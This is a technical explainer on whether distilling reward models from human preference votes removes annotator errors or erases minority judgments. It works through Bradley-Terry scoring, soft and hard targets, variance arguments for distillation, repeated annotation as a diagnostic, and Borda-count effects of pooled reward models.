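# Does distilling a reward model remove label noise or erase minority judgments?

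## Reward model distillation and the two kinds of disagreement

A reward model scores responses, usually text from a chatbot, to predict how much people would prefer them. Developers use the scores to train language models. The reward model learns from human judgments, but people shown the same two answers often disagree about which is better. In distillation, a first model, the teacher, produces fixed outputs, and a second model, the student, learns from those outputs instead of (or alongside) the conflicting human labels. The student sometimes does better on tests than a model trained directly on the human labels.

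That gain could come from removing label noise or from removing the considered judgments of a minority, meaning fewer than half of the relevant people. Noisy labels are those that the people who gave them would take back on reflection, such as slips, misreadings and careless clicks. Other labels reflect legitimate disagreement, where attentive people read both answers correctly but differ in values, taste or interpretation. Removing noise leaves the student model with fewer errors to learn, while removing minority judgments loses information about what people want.

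### From comparisons to scores

Developers rely on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often also grading how strong the preference is. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually then reduce the grade to a binary record of which response was chosen and which was rejected, which discards most of that detail. The chosen response may also be incorrect, because the annotator only judged it better than the other one.

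Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, MultiPref with four annotators and HelpSteer2 with three to five. They describe majority voting as the standard way to merge the labels. The original release of HelpSteer2 went further and left out samples with high disagreement. Minority judgments can therefore be lost before any reward model exists, so not all of the loss should be attributed to distillation.

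Suppose that ten annotators compare responses A and B, and seven choose A. To turn votes like these into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength and sets the chance that A wins at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, which is convenient because a neural network outputs any number. The chance then becomes

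$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the reward margin, $r_A - r_B$, so adding five to both scores doesn't change it. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

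$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If all ten votes on the seven-to-three pair enter training as separate examples, the average loss at margin $m$ is $-0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(m)=0.7$, which gives $m = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so the fitted margin can, in principle, preserve the split. If the developer first takes a majority vote, only "A beat B" remains. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. In practice the margin stays finite because the model shares its parameters across many pairs and usually trains for a single pass over the data, but the majority label does not push it toward 0.85.

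Developers use the reward model's scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In rejection sampling, they generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the best-scoring ones and train on those. Best-of-N sampling returns the top-scoring response to the user without further training. When the selection is only between A and B, A wins every time, whether its margin is 0.85 or 10.

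### Three practices under one name

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Averaging the predictions of many networks improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation, so Hinton and his colleagues trained one small network to reproduce the large system's probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs. The researchers attributed the improvement to information in the outputs that plain labels lack. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

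Every image in that experiment had a correct label. A probability split between "2" and "3" described how much an image resembled each digit, not a disagreement among people about the label. Preference comparisons are not guaranteed to have a correct answer, and "reward distillation" now refers to at least three ways of applying the method to them.

The use closest to the original sense of distillation is compressing a large reward model into a smaller one, mostly for speed. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a system for training video models of robots, the teacher takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video and the student about 20 milliseconds. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters graded a subset of code files, and a student with half a billion parameters learned to approximate the grades at roughly a hundredth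 of the cost. The stated goal was to rank files well enough for filtering, not to reproduce the teacher's scores exactly. The usual loss, which *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) gives in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the student's score and the frozen teacher's. The student in *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, matches the teacher's whole distribution over possible scores rather than a single number.

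Another practice has no student reward model at all. The student is the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, start from the fact that a policy $\pi$ implies a reward of its own, namely how much more probable it makes a response than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which training began. They train the policy until its implied margin matches the teacher's margin, by minimising

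$$\big( m - \beta\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2) \big)^2, \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

averaged over pairs of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$. Here $m$ is the teacher's margin between the two responses, and $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes $y_i$ than the reference model does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy stays tied to the reference model, and it matters a good deal for anyone worried about minorities. With a teacher margin of 0.85 and $\beta = 1$, a perfect student multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 7/3. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by almost 4,800. A mild teacher can therefore produce a policy that hardly ever writes B. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats the same family of methods under the name "preference distillation" and adds that the pairs used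 to fit the reward model and the pairs used to train the policy can come from different datasets. Fisch and colleagues are frank about the weak point, which is that somebody still has to extract a reliable reward model from preference data that may be noisy.

In the remaining practice, the teacher is a general-purpose language model used as an annotator (an LLM annotator), and the student is a reward model trained on its labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model which of two responses was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses affected the result, they ran the prompt in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This produced labels such as 0.6 to 0.4, and they wrote that training a reward model on such labels "can be viewed as a form of model distillation". Zhou, Huang and colleagues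 (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, call the practice standard, though they say most of its users record only which response was preferred. Their method has the teacher score both responses and trains the student to match the difference between the scores. The practice is popular largely because it is cheap. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more and a machine comparison under a cent.

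This last practice differs from the other two because an off-the-shelf LLM annotator may never have been trained on any human vote on the pair, whereas a reward model trained on the ten votes has at least the three votes for B in its training data. The annotator's 0.6 measures its own uncertainty between two answers, which may or may not resemble the share of people who would choose A. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. If that is right, a cleaner label from such a teacher could still be systematically skewed.

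### Hard, soft and deterministic targets

A training target is the output a model is trained to produce for a given item. A hard target is only the winning option, such as "A". A soft target assigns probabilities to the options, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A reward margin also counts as a soft target because the Bradley–Terry formula converts it directly into a probability.

A target is deterministic if it is the same every time the same item appears, whether it is hard or soft. If one of the ten annotators is drawn at random each time the pair appears, the target is hard but not deterministic, with a 70% chance of being "A" and a 30% chance of being "B". A target fixed at 0.7 is deterministic and soft, while the majority vote is deterministic and hard. Arguments for distillation often rest on the consistency of the teacher's outputs, but consistency alone does not erase minority judgments.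 A fixed 0.7 records the total amount of dissent as faithfully as ten separate votes do. When Fisch and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the best policy for a given reward, they assume that the reward is deterministic and finite, but they don't need it to be hard.

However, soft labels can be converted to hard ones at some stage. Lee and colleagues trained on soft labels, but they rounded [0.6, 0.4] to [1, 0] when measuring how well the LLM annotator agreed with people.

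### Two ways to get seven votes out of ten

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) concluded that disagreement among annotators carries information about the sentence they are labeling. They rejected the long-standing practice of treating conflicting labels as a defect, which most dataset builders followed, and the assumption behind it that every item has one correct label. They asked crowds of workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. The workers agreed on a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over whether the same relation was expressed in a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. A deep reading suggests that antibiotics treat typhus, while a shallow one finds no clear statement either way.

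Their method still flagged a worker as low quality if that person consistently disagreed with the crowd and also failed to agree with any other worker. This is a sensible rule for catching spam, but it would also flag a careful annotator whose views nobody else in the pool shared.

Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the current terms for the two kinds of disagreement. Human label variation is plausible variation among people doing their best, while errors are differences caused by things like lapses of attention. Plank sorted existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by discarding disputed items, and those that learn from it, and described separating errors from signal as an unsolved and largely overlooked problem. The criticism has since grown into its own literature. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020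 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap" in which annotation practice treats disagreement as technical noise. The question is less settled among people who train reward models, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* still lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the field's open questions.

The question is hard because the ten annotators' votes fit two different explanations. In the error case, everyone prefers A, but each annotator records the wrong answer 30% of the time. In the divided case, nobody makes mistakes, and 70% of people firmly prefer A while 30% firmly prefer B. The chance that exactly seven of ten randomly drawn annotators choose A is about 27% in both cases, and the chances of every other count also match, so collecting more votes on this pair from new people would not help tell the cases apart. Asking the same people again would help, because someone who chose B will choose B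 again in the divided case but, if mistakes are independent, will switch to A with probability 0.7 in the error case.

A teacher could summarise the votes in any of three ways, and whether the summary is accurate depends on which case holds.

| Target | Type | Error case | Divided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | hard | correct for everyone | drops the 30% who prefer B |
| 0.7 for A | soft | preserves the mistakes as doubt | matches the share of people |
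| margin of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 | soft | same as 0.7 | same as 0.7 |

Real data probably mix the two kinds of disagreement. If 80% of people prefer A and everyone slips one time in six, the votes again come out at 70%. A teacher that moved the target from 0.7 to 0.8 would then be correcting mistakes, but moving it further, to 1, would erase the minority's preferences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds this ambiguity into a statistical framework for labelling. The framework allows either one truth shared by everyone or a separate truth for each annotator, and it includes a diagnostic for which fits a given task better. Estimates vary on how much of the disagreement in actual preference data is error.

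When a distilled student beats a reward model trained on raw labels (each one annotator's judgment before any voting), the teacher may have filtered out mistakes. It may also have filtered out minority judgments, so that the student scores higher by siding with the majority more often. Accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, because it usually means the share of test pairs on which a model gives the labelled winner the higher score. Suppose seven of ten annotators chose A over B, and the test label is A. If a student switches from ranking B first to ranking A first, its accuracy rises by the same amount whether the three votes for B were mistakes or real preferences. The switch suits everyone if they were mistakes, but goes against three people in ten if they were real preferences.

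Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the margin. A student with a margin of 0.85 on the pair, which corresponds to a 70% chance, gets the same accuracy score as one with a margin of 5, which corresponds to more than 99%. The choice of test items can further hide this difference. For summarisation, Lee and colleagues measured the LLM annotator's agreement with people only on examples where the human annotator had stated a preference with high confidence. One annotator's confidence is different from agreement among ten, but such a filter probably removes many pairs on which people would split. A labeller that treated every seven-to-three pair as unanimous would therefore lose little accuracy on such a test.

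## Theory: why a teacher's targets can be easier to learn from than human votes

The statistical case for distillation treats each human vote as a measurement. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn annotator labels A as the better response, and take it to be exactly 0.7 for the pair that split seven to three. Record a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Over many annotators the votes average out to 0.7, so a single vote is an unbiased estimate of $p$. It is also a poor one, because it misses by 0.3 when the annotator picks A and by 0.7 when the annotator picks B. The average squared miss, or variance, is

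$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = p(1-p) = 0.21,$$

and the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $0.21/n$.

A teacher gives a fixed number $q$ for the pair, which may be wrong, with a squared error of $(q-p)^2$. The teacher's target is closer to $p$ than the votes are, on average, when

$$(q-p)^2 < \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With one vote per pair, this condition is easy to meet. Any $q$ from about 0.25 to 1 meets it, including some values that favour the wrong response. A teacher can often do much better, because it has learned from thousands of other pairs, and the votes on similar pairs carry information about this one.

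The hard target "A" amounts to $q = 1$, so its squared error is 0.09. That is lower than the error of one vote (0.21) or the average of two (0.105), but higher than that of the average of three (0.07). In general, the hard target has the lower error when the number of votes is below $p/(1-p)$, the odds in favour of the majority. On a pair that splits 95 to 5, it is more accurate than the average of as many as 18 votes, but on a pair that splits 55 to 45, it is more accurate than only a single vote. Averaging more votes reduces the error because individual votes miss in both directions and their errors cancel, while extra copies of the target "A" all repeat the same overstatement.

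| Target for the pair | Mean squared error against 0.7 | How often it favours the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| one vote | 0.21 | 70% |
| average of two votes | 0.105 | 70%, if a coin breaks ties |
| average of three votes | 0.07 | 78% |
| fixed 0.8 | 0.01 | always |
| fixed "A" | 0.09 | always |

The hard target gets a perfect score when measured by agreement with the majority. So does the fixed 0.8, although its squared error is only a ninth as large. Three votes score worse than the hard target, even though their squared error is lower. A developer who checks students only against majority labels will therefore see hard targets as an improvement with no drawback. The drawback would be obvious under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because 30% of votes go to B and a student that became certain of A would have an infinite expected loss.

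### Conflicting votes and their average

It is tempting to think that conflicting labels teach a model something false, and that a consistent target corrects it. The mathematics doesn't support this. If the student gives A a probability of $s$, its cross-entropy loss on a vote $Y$ is $-Y\log s-(1-Y)\log(1-s)$. The vote enters this formula linearly, so averaging over votes simply replaces $Y$ with its mean:

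$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Y\log s-(1-Y)\log(1-s)\big] = -p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s).$$

The right-hand side is the loss on the single soft target $p$. Training on many contradictory votes therefore has the same expected loss as training on their average, and the same best answer, $s = 0.7$, so raw votes are noisy but not biased. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove the same result for any number of possible answers, provided the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

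Human votes and a teacher's targets differ in how training reaches the right answer. Each example pushes the student's margin up or down by an amount proportional to the target minus $s$. Once $s$ reaches 0.7, a vote for A still pushes the margin up in proportion to 0.3, and a vote for B pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, but they keep the student jittering around the right answer. A fixed target of 0.7 produces no push at that point. Morad and colleagues show that with exact probabilities, this jitter disappears from the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks.

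An imperfect teacher brings back jitter in proportion to the variance of its errors, and distillation helps only while this jitter is smaller than the jitter from raw labels. For two responses whose probabilities sum to one, the break-even variance is again $p(1-p)$, or 0.21 here. This part of the analysis assumes that the teacher's errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a teacher that consistently exaggerates majorities and could therefore erase minority judgments.

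### Good probabilities matter more than accuracy

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument. It starts with an ideal "Bayes teacher" that supplies the true probability of each label. For any fixed student, the losses computed with those probabilities and with single labels are both unbiased estimates of the loss on the whole population, but the estimate from probabilities has equal or lower variance. If a student gives A a 70% chance, its loss on our pair is 0.36 when the vote goes to A and 1.20 when it goes to B, but always 0.61 with the soft target. The variances are equal only when the label makes no difference to the loss, for instance because everyone votes the same way.

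Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. For these, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its population loss. Roughly,

$$\text{squared gap} \;\le\; \frac{\text{variance of the loss on teacher targets}}{N} \;+\; C\cdot(\text{teacher's typical error})^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. More examples shrink the variance term and leave the teacher's error untouched, just as more copies of "A" leave the 0.09 in place. The teacher's error itself has two sources. A simple teacher may be unable to represent the true probabilities, while a complex one may vary too much with the sample it happened to see. The derivation assumes that teacher and student learn from separate samples, and the researchers warn that the bound may be loose. It also gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a teacher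 with bad probabilities could still turn out to be useful.

Their experiments suggest that the quality of the probabilities matters. On synthetic data with known probabilities, they distorted a perfect teacher's outputs without changing which answer had the highest probability. The most extreme distortions would turn a 0.7 into 0.95 or into almost exactly 0.5. All the teachers were equally accurate, but students did best with the undistorted one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, teacher networks became more accurate as they got deeper, but the best student came from a fairly shallow teacher of 14 layers, whose probabilities were better. Morad and colleagues later found a similar pattern on the same images. They made an adjustment to trained teachers that was meant to improve their probabilities. It made every teacher slightly less accurate, but the students still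 improved in 11 of 12 teacher–student pairings.

It is less clear how far all this explains higher accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that the variance result follows directly from a textbook identity about variances, and objects that it doesn't explain why minimising the less variable loss should make the student more accurate. The objection is fair, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the student's prediction falls, and a prediction can move closer to 0.7 without changing sides. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, likewise describes the analysis as mainly an account of expected loss.

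In this work, "true probability" means the probability of each label given the item, whatever produced the labels. In the earlier mixed example, 80% of people prefer A but slips bring the votes down to 70%, so the ideal teacher outputs 0.7. This teacher preserves the minority judgments but doesn't correct the slips.

### A teacher that learned from the same votes

Menon and colleagues keep the teacher's data separate from the student's. In practice, a developer may train both on the same items, which makes any improvement harder to explain. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, studied self-distillation, in which the teacher and student share both their training data and their architecture.

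Das and Sanghavi first analyzed linear regression, where each label equals a true value plus random noise. The student gives weight $\xi$ to the teacher's predictions and $1-\xi$ to the original labels. As $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, label noise affects the student less, but its average estimate moves further from the truth. The best $\xi$ increases with the amount of noise and can exceed 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight, an effect they call "anti-learning" the labels. In preference data, a vote for B would then count as evidence for A. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.6 and the only recorded vote went to B, a $\xi$ of 1.2 would raise the target for A to 0.72.

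The second result concerns classification with two equally common classes, where a fraction $f$ of the labels is flipped at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, no overlap between the features of the two classes, and equal similarity between any two items of the same class. For an intermediate range of $f$, the teacher classifies only the unflipped share $1-f$ correctly, while a student trained only on the teacher's soft outputs reaches 100% accuracy. With moderate regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model from fitting each label too closely), the proof covers values of $f$ from 37.5% to 46.1%.

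Solving their equations for that setting with 40% of labels flipped gives the teacher a probability for the true class of about 0.69 on correctly labelled items and 0.47 on flipped ones, so it narrowly gets every flipped item wrong. The student's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.57, so it gets them all right. Each model's output is roughly a weighted average of the item's own target and the average target for its class, which is 0.6. The student repeats this averaging with the teacher's probabilities as its targets, which raises the flipped items above 0.5.

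The theorem assumes that every flipped label is an error, but its equations would be the same if the items were comparisons on which 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, with a single vote recorded for each. The student's outputs of 0.62 and 0.57 are closer to the real 60% than the teacher's were, so they represent the minority better as probabilities. But the student's choices represent the minority worse, because it now favours the majority's response on every item, including those where the recorded vote was a dissent. The rise in "accuracy" from 60% to 100% comes entirely from switching to the majority's response on those items. Whether distillation has erased anything here depends on whether the developer uses the probability or only the winner.

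A student trained on hard targets does not see the teacher's probability. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can improve by retraining on its own yes-or-no predictions when a large share of labels are random flips and the dataset is neither too small nor too large. The benefit grows with the distance between the classes. In one illustration with well-separated classes, accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%. The paper also tests a variant that keeps only the items whose given label matches the model's prediction. Its application is privacy protection, where the developer adds random flips on purpose and knows that they are errors. The same filter on preference data would discard the votes for B on every pair where the model predicts A, even though the developer would not know whether those votes were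 errors.

These results don't guarantee that distillation will help. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) notes that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs can be substantially worse than the teacher. For ridge regression, a regularised form of linear regression, the paper proves that the right blend of the teacher's and student's predictions nearly always beats the teacher. The teacher's outputs on unlabelled data don't contain enough information to find that blend, but a small set of labelled examples does. For preferences, those examples would be human votes, so the developer would again have to decide whose votes to collect.

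### Majority labels and graded labels

A majority vote varies less than a single vote, but it is a biased estimate of the share of people who prefer each response. If each annotator has a 0.7 chance of choosing response A, then A wins 78% of three-person votes and 90% of nine-person votes. Adding annotators therefore moves the average majority label further from 0.7.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares fitting a classifier to all $m$ votes on each item with fitting it to the majority vote alone. If the model describes the voting correctly, using every vote gives calibrated probabilities, and the variance of the estimated boundary between the classes falls in proportion to $1/m$. With majority labels, the variance falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the model becomes overconfident by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}$.

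But if the model misdescribes how people vote, for instance because some annotators are more reliable than it assumes, extra votes per item largely stop helping the method that uses them all, while the majority method keeps improving at its slower rate. Someone who only needs to know which response most people prefer may reasonably choose majority labels. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that all annotators share one underlying classifier and differ at most in how reliably they apply it, so the minority in their model is always mistaken.

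*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) is the analysis closest to reward models. It covers labels with grades between "A is better" and "B is better", and its central condition is that the grades, as numbers from 0 to 1, average to the population share $p$. Under this condition, all such labels have the same expected loss, so the equivalence between raw votes and their average also holds for graded scales. Finer grades then reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data.

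Grades could greatly reduce the variance of the labels. Suppose annotators use a five-step scale, and on our pair 80% of them answer 0.75 and 20% answer 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.21. A plain vote has the largest variance of any label between 0 and 1 with that average. The reduction depends on annotators having moderate views. In the divided case, where every preference is firm, everyone picks an end of the scale and the variance stays at 0.21.

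*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* applies the same reasoning to distillation, treating the teacher's soft labels as another kind of graded feedback. The student's error then has a bias term, which comes from the gap between the teacher's average output and the true share, and a variance term, which distillation reduces. To isolate the reduction in variance, the paper assumes that the teacher is unbiased. This assumption is reasonable for showing why soft labels help, but it excludes a teacher that turns a true share of 0.7 into 0.95.

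### Asking the same annotator twice

These calculations are the same whether the three votes for B are mistakes or convictions. In both the error case and the divided case, $p$ is 0.7 and a vote has variance 0.21, so a teacher that outputs 0.7 gives the student the same gain. That teacher removes the chance variation in whether the annotator slipped that day or which kind of person got the pair. The 0.7 still reflects the slips or convictions, but a single score for the pair doesn't show whose they were.

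A teacher starts to remove label noise or minority judgments only when its output moves away from 0.7, and we can't tell from the labels whether that move is an improvement. If the output moves all the way to "A", its squared error relative to what people actually prefer falls by 0.09 in the error case and rises by 0.09 in the divided case.

Asking the same annotator twice could show which case holds. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how companies can monitor preference annotators when an unusual label doesn't prove a mistake. Companies usually have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. The paper estimates that on three of four public preference datasets, even an idealised inspector would need to check roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator, mostly because so many pairs are close calls. It proposes giving each annotator some items twice and counting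 how often their answers match. The answers of someone who labels at random will match about half the time, while a careful annotator's will nearly always match, whatever other people think.

In the error case, an annotator repeats the first answer with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, by being right twice or wrong twice. In the divided case, the annotator always repeats it. If the votes for B were errors, ten repeated pairs would all match only about four times in a thousand, so a few repeats are enough to tell the two cases apart.

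The test also works when the causes are mixed. If each vote is a slip with probability $e$, answers match at a rate of $1-2e(1-e)$, so the match rate reveals $e$. The share of people who really prefer A is then

$$\frac{p-e}{1-2e}.$$

If 70% of votes are for A and the match rate is 72%, then the slip rate is about one in six and the real share for A is 80%, as in the mixed example. A developer would then have evidence for a target of 0.8.

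This calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely for everyone. If someone misreads a confusing prompt the same way twice, or remembers a mistaken first answer and repeats it, the calculation would treat the error as a conviction. It could also treat a change of answer as a slip when the annotator read everything correctly but found the two responses almost equally good. Liu and colleagues allow for this with a separate term for careful annotators who change their answer, and they expect that term to be small.

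## Theory: what a single reward score keeps of a divided population

The difference between two responses' rewards can represent a seven-to-three split exactly. The variance argument for distillation considers each pair separately, but a reward model has to score all the responses to a prompt on one scale. With three or more responses, there may be no set of scores that fits the votes, no matter how many people vote or how carefully. The reward model can therefore lose information about the minority before anyone trains a student.

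Suppose 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes by their own ranking without error, each of the three pairs splits 70 to 30. None of this disagreement is noise, so anything training removes from it is a minority judgment.

### Losing track of who voted

A pooled reward model is trained on annotators' votes without information about who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was following. Instructions can differ within a dataset, since some datasets mix votes for the more helpful response with votes for the less harmful one.

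When votes are anonymous, a developer can't tell which ones came from the same person. If 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 70–30. The splits are the same if 40% rank them A, B, C and 15% hold each of the rankings A, C, B; B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In this second population, nobody holds the ranking C, B, A, and 30% of people put B first, which nobody did in the first. Collecting more anonymous votes on these pairs wouldn't help the developer tell the two populations apart.

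Linking two votes from each person would distinguish the two populations. In the opposed groups, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second population only 57% of those who prefer A to B do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing this more generally. Under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types in the population, whereas one comparison can't even separate general indifference from an even split between people with strong opposing views.

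### Putting the votes on one scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3, and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. In the example A beats C only 70% of the time, so no set of scores can match all three win rates exactly.

When all three pairs are equally common, symmetry puts the scores at $t$, 0 and $-t$. The loss is smallest when the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual one. A wins 70% of its comparisons, so

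$$\frac{\sigma(t)+\sigma(2t)}{2}=0.7,$$

which gives $t \approx 0.58$. With scores of 0.58, 0 and −0.58, the model predicts that 64% of people prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C, and 76% prefer A to C. The true figure is 70% each time. Soft targets from this teacher therefore put the minority at 36% on two of the pairs and at 24% on the third. The understatement falls on A against C, the pair made up of the two groups' favourites.

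The same scores would also perfectly fit a population with no minority. In such a population, everyone might mildly prefer A to B and B to C but waver from one occasion to the next, so that A beats B in 64% of votes, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 76%. A scalar teacher would give identical targets for these people and for the two opposed groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, this compromise leads the fitted scores to rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response, which is 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. It determines the order of the scores but not the margins between them.

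Borda count can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so a pooled reward model scores red highest, although three of the five people like blue best. A hard target from that teacher would name red the winner over blue, against 60% of the votes, so distillation would pass on an error about what the majority prefers.

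If green made up less than a fifth of the responses that the developer sampled for comparison, blue would win instead of red, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a related weakness. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding paraphrases to the comparison set can shift the scores of the other responses. The developer can also change the winner by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so it ranks first.

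Borda count also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to four wins and blue would win with six. Such a vote is deliberate but insincere, so it is neither noise nor disagreement.

Real reward models do not meet the theorem's third assumption, because the same parameters produce every score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda count at least respects unanimity, so a response that everyone prefers to another also scores higher. The survey reports that this guarantee can fail when the score must be a linear function of fixed features, so the model may rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

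### Losing how much people care

A vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose everyone in the two opposed groups gets a satisfaction of 1 from their first choice and 0 from their last. The votes are the same whether B is worth 0.8 or 0.2 to everyone. If it is worth 0.8, always giving B produces an average satisfaction of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for always giving A, but if it is worth only 0.2, A is far better.

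To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

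The paper proves that the fitted scores rank responses by average satisfaction when individual tastes scatter around the average in the same way for every response, independently of one another. It also proves that, in general, no method can guarantee this ranking from anonymous comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, similarly conclude that the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user, but that finding it requires extra information about the annotators. Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

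Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction a developer could lose. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$. The larger $k$ is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. The distortion of a training method is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, for the least favourable population. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

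$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. $D$ is only 1.08 at $k=1$. At $k=5$, where someone choosing between a utility of 1 and a utility of 0 gets it right 99% of the time, $D$ is about 2.5.

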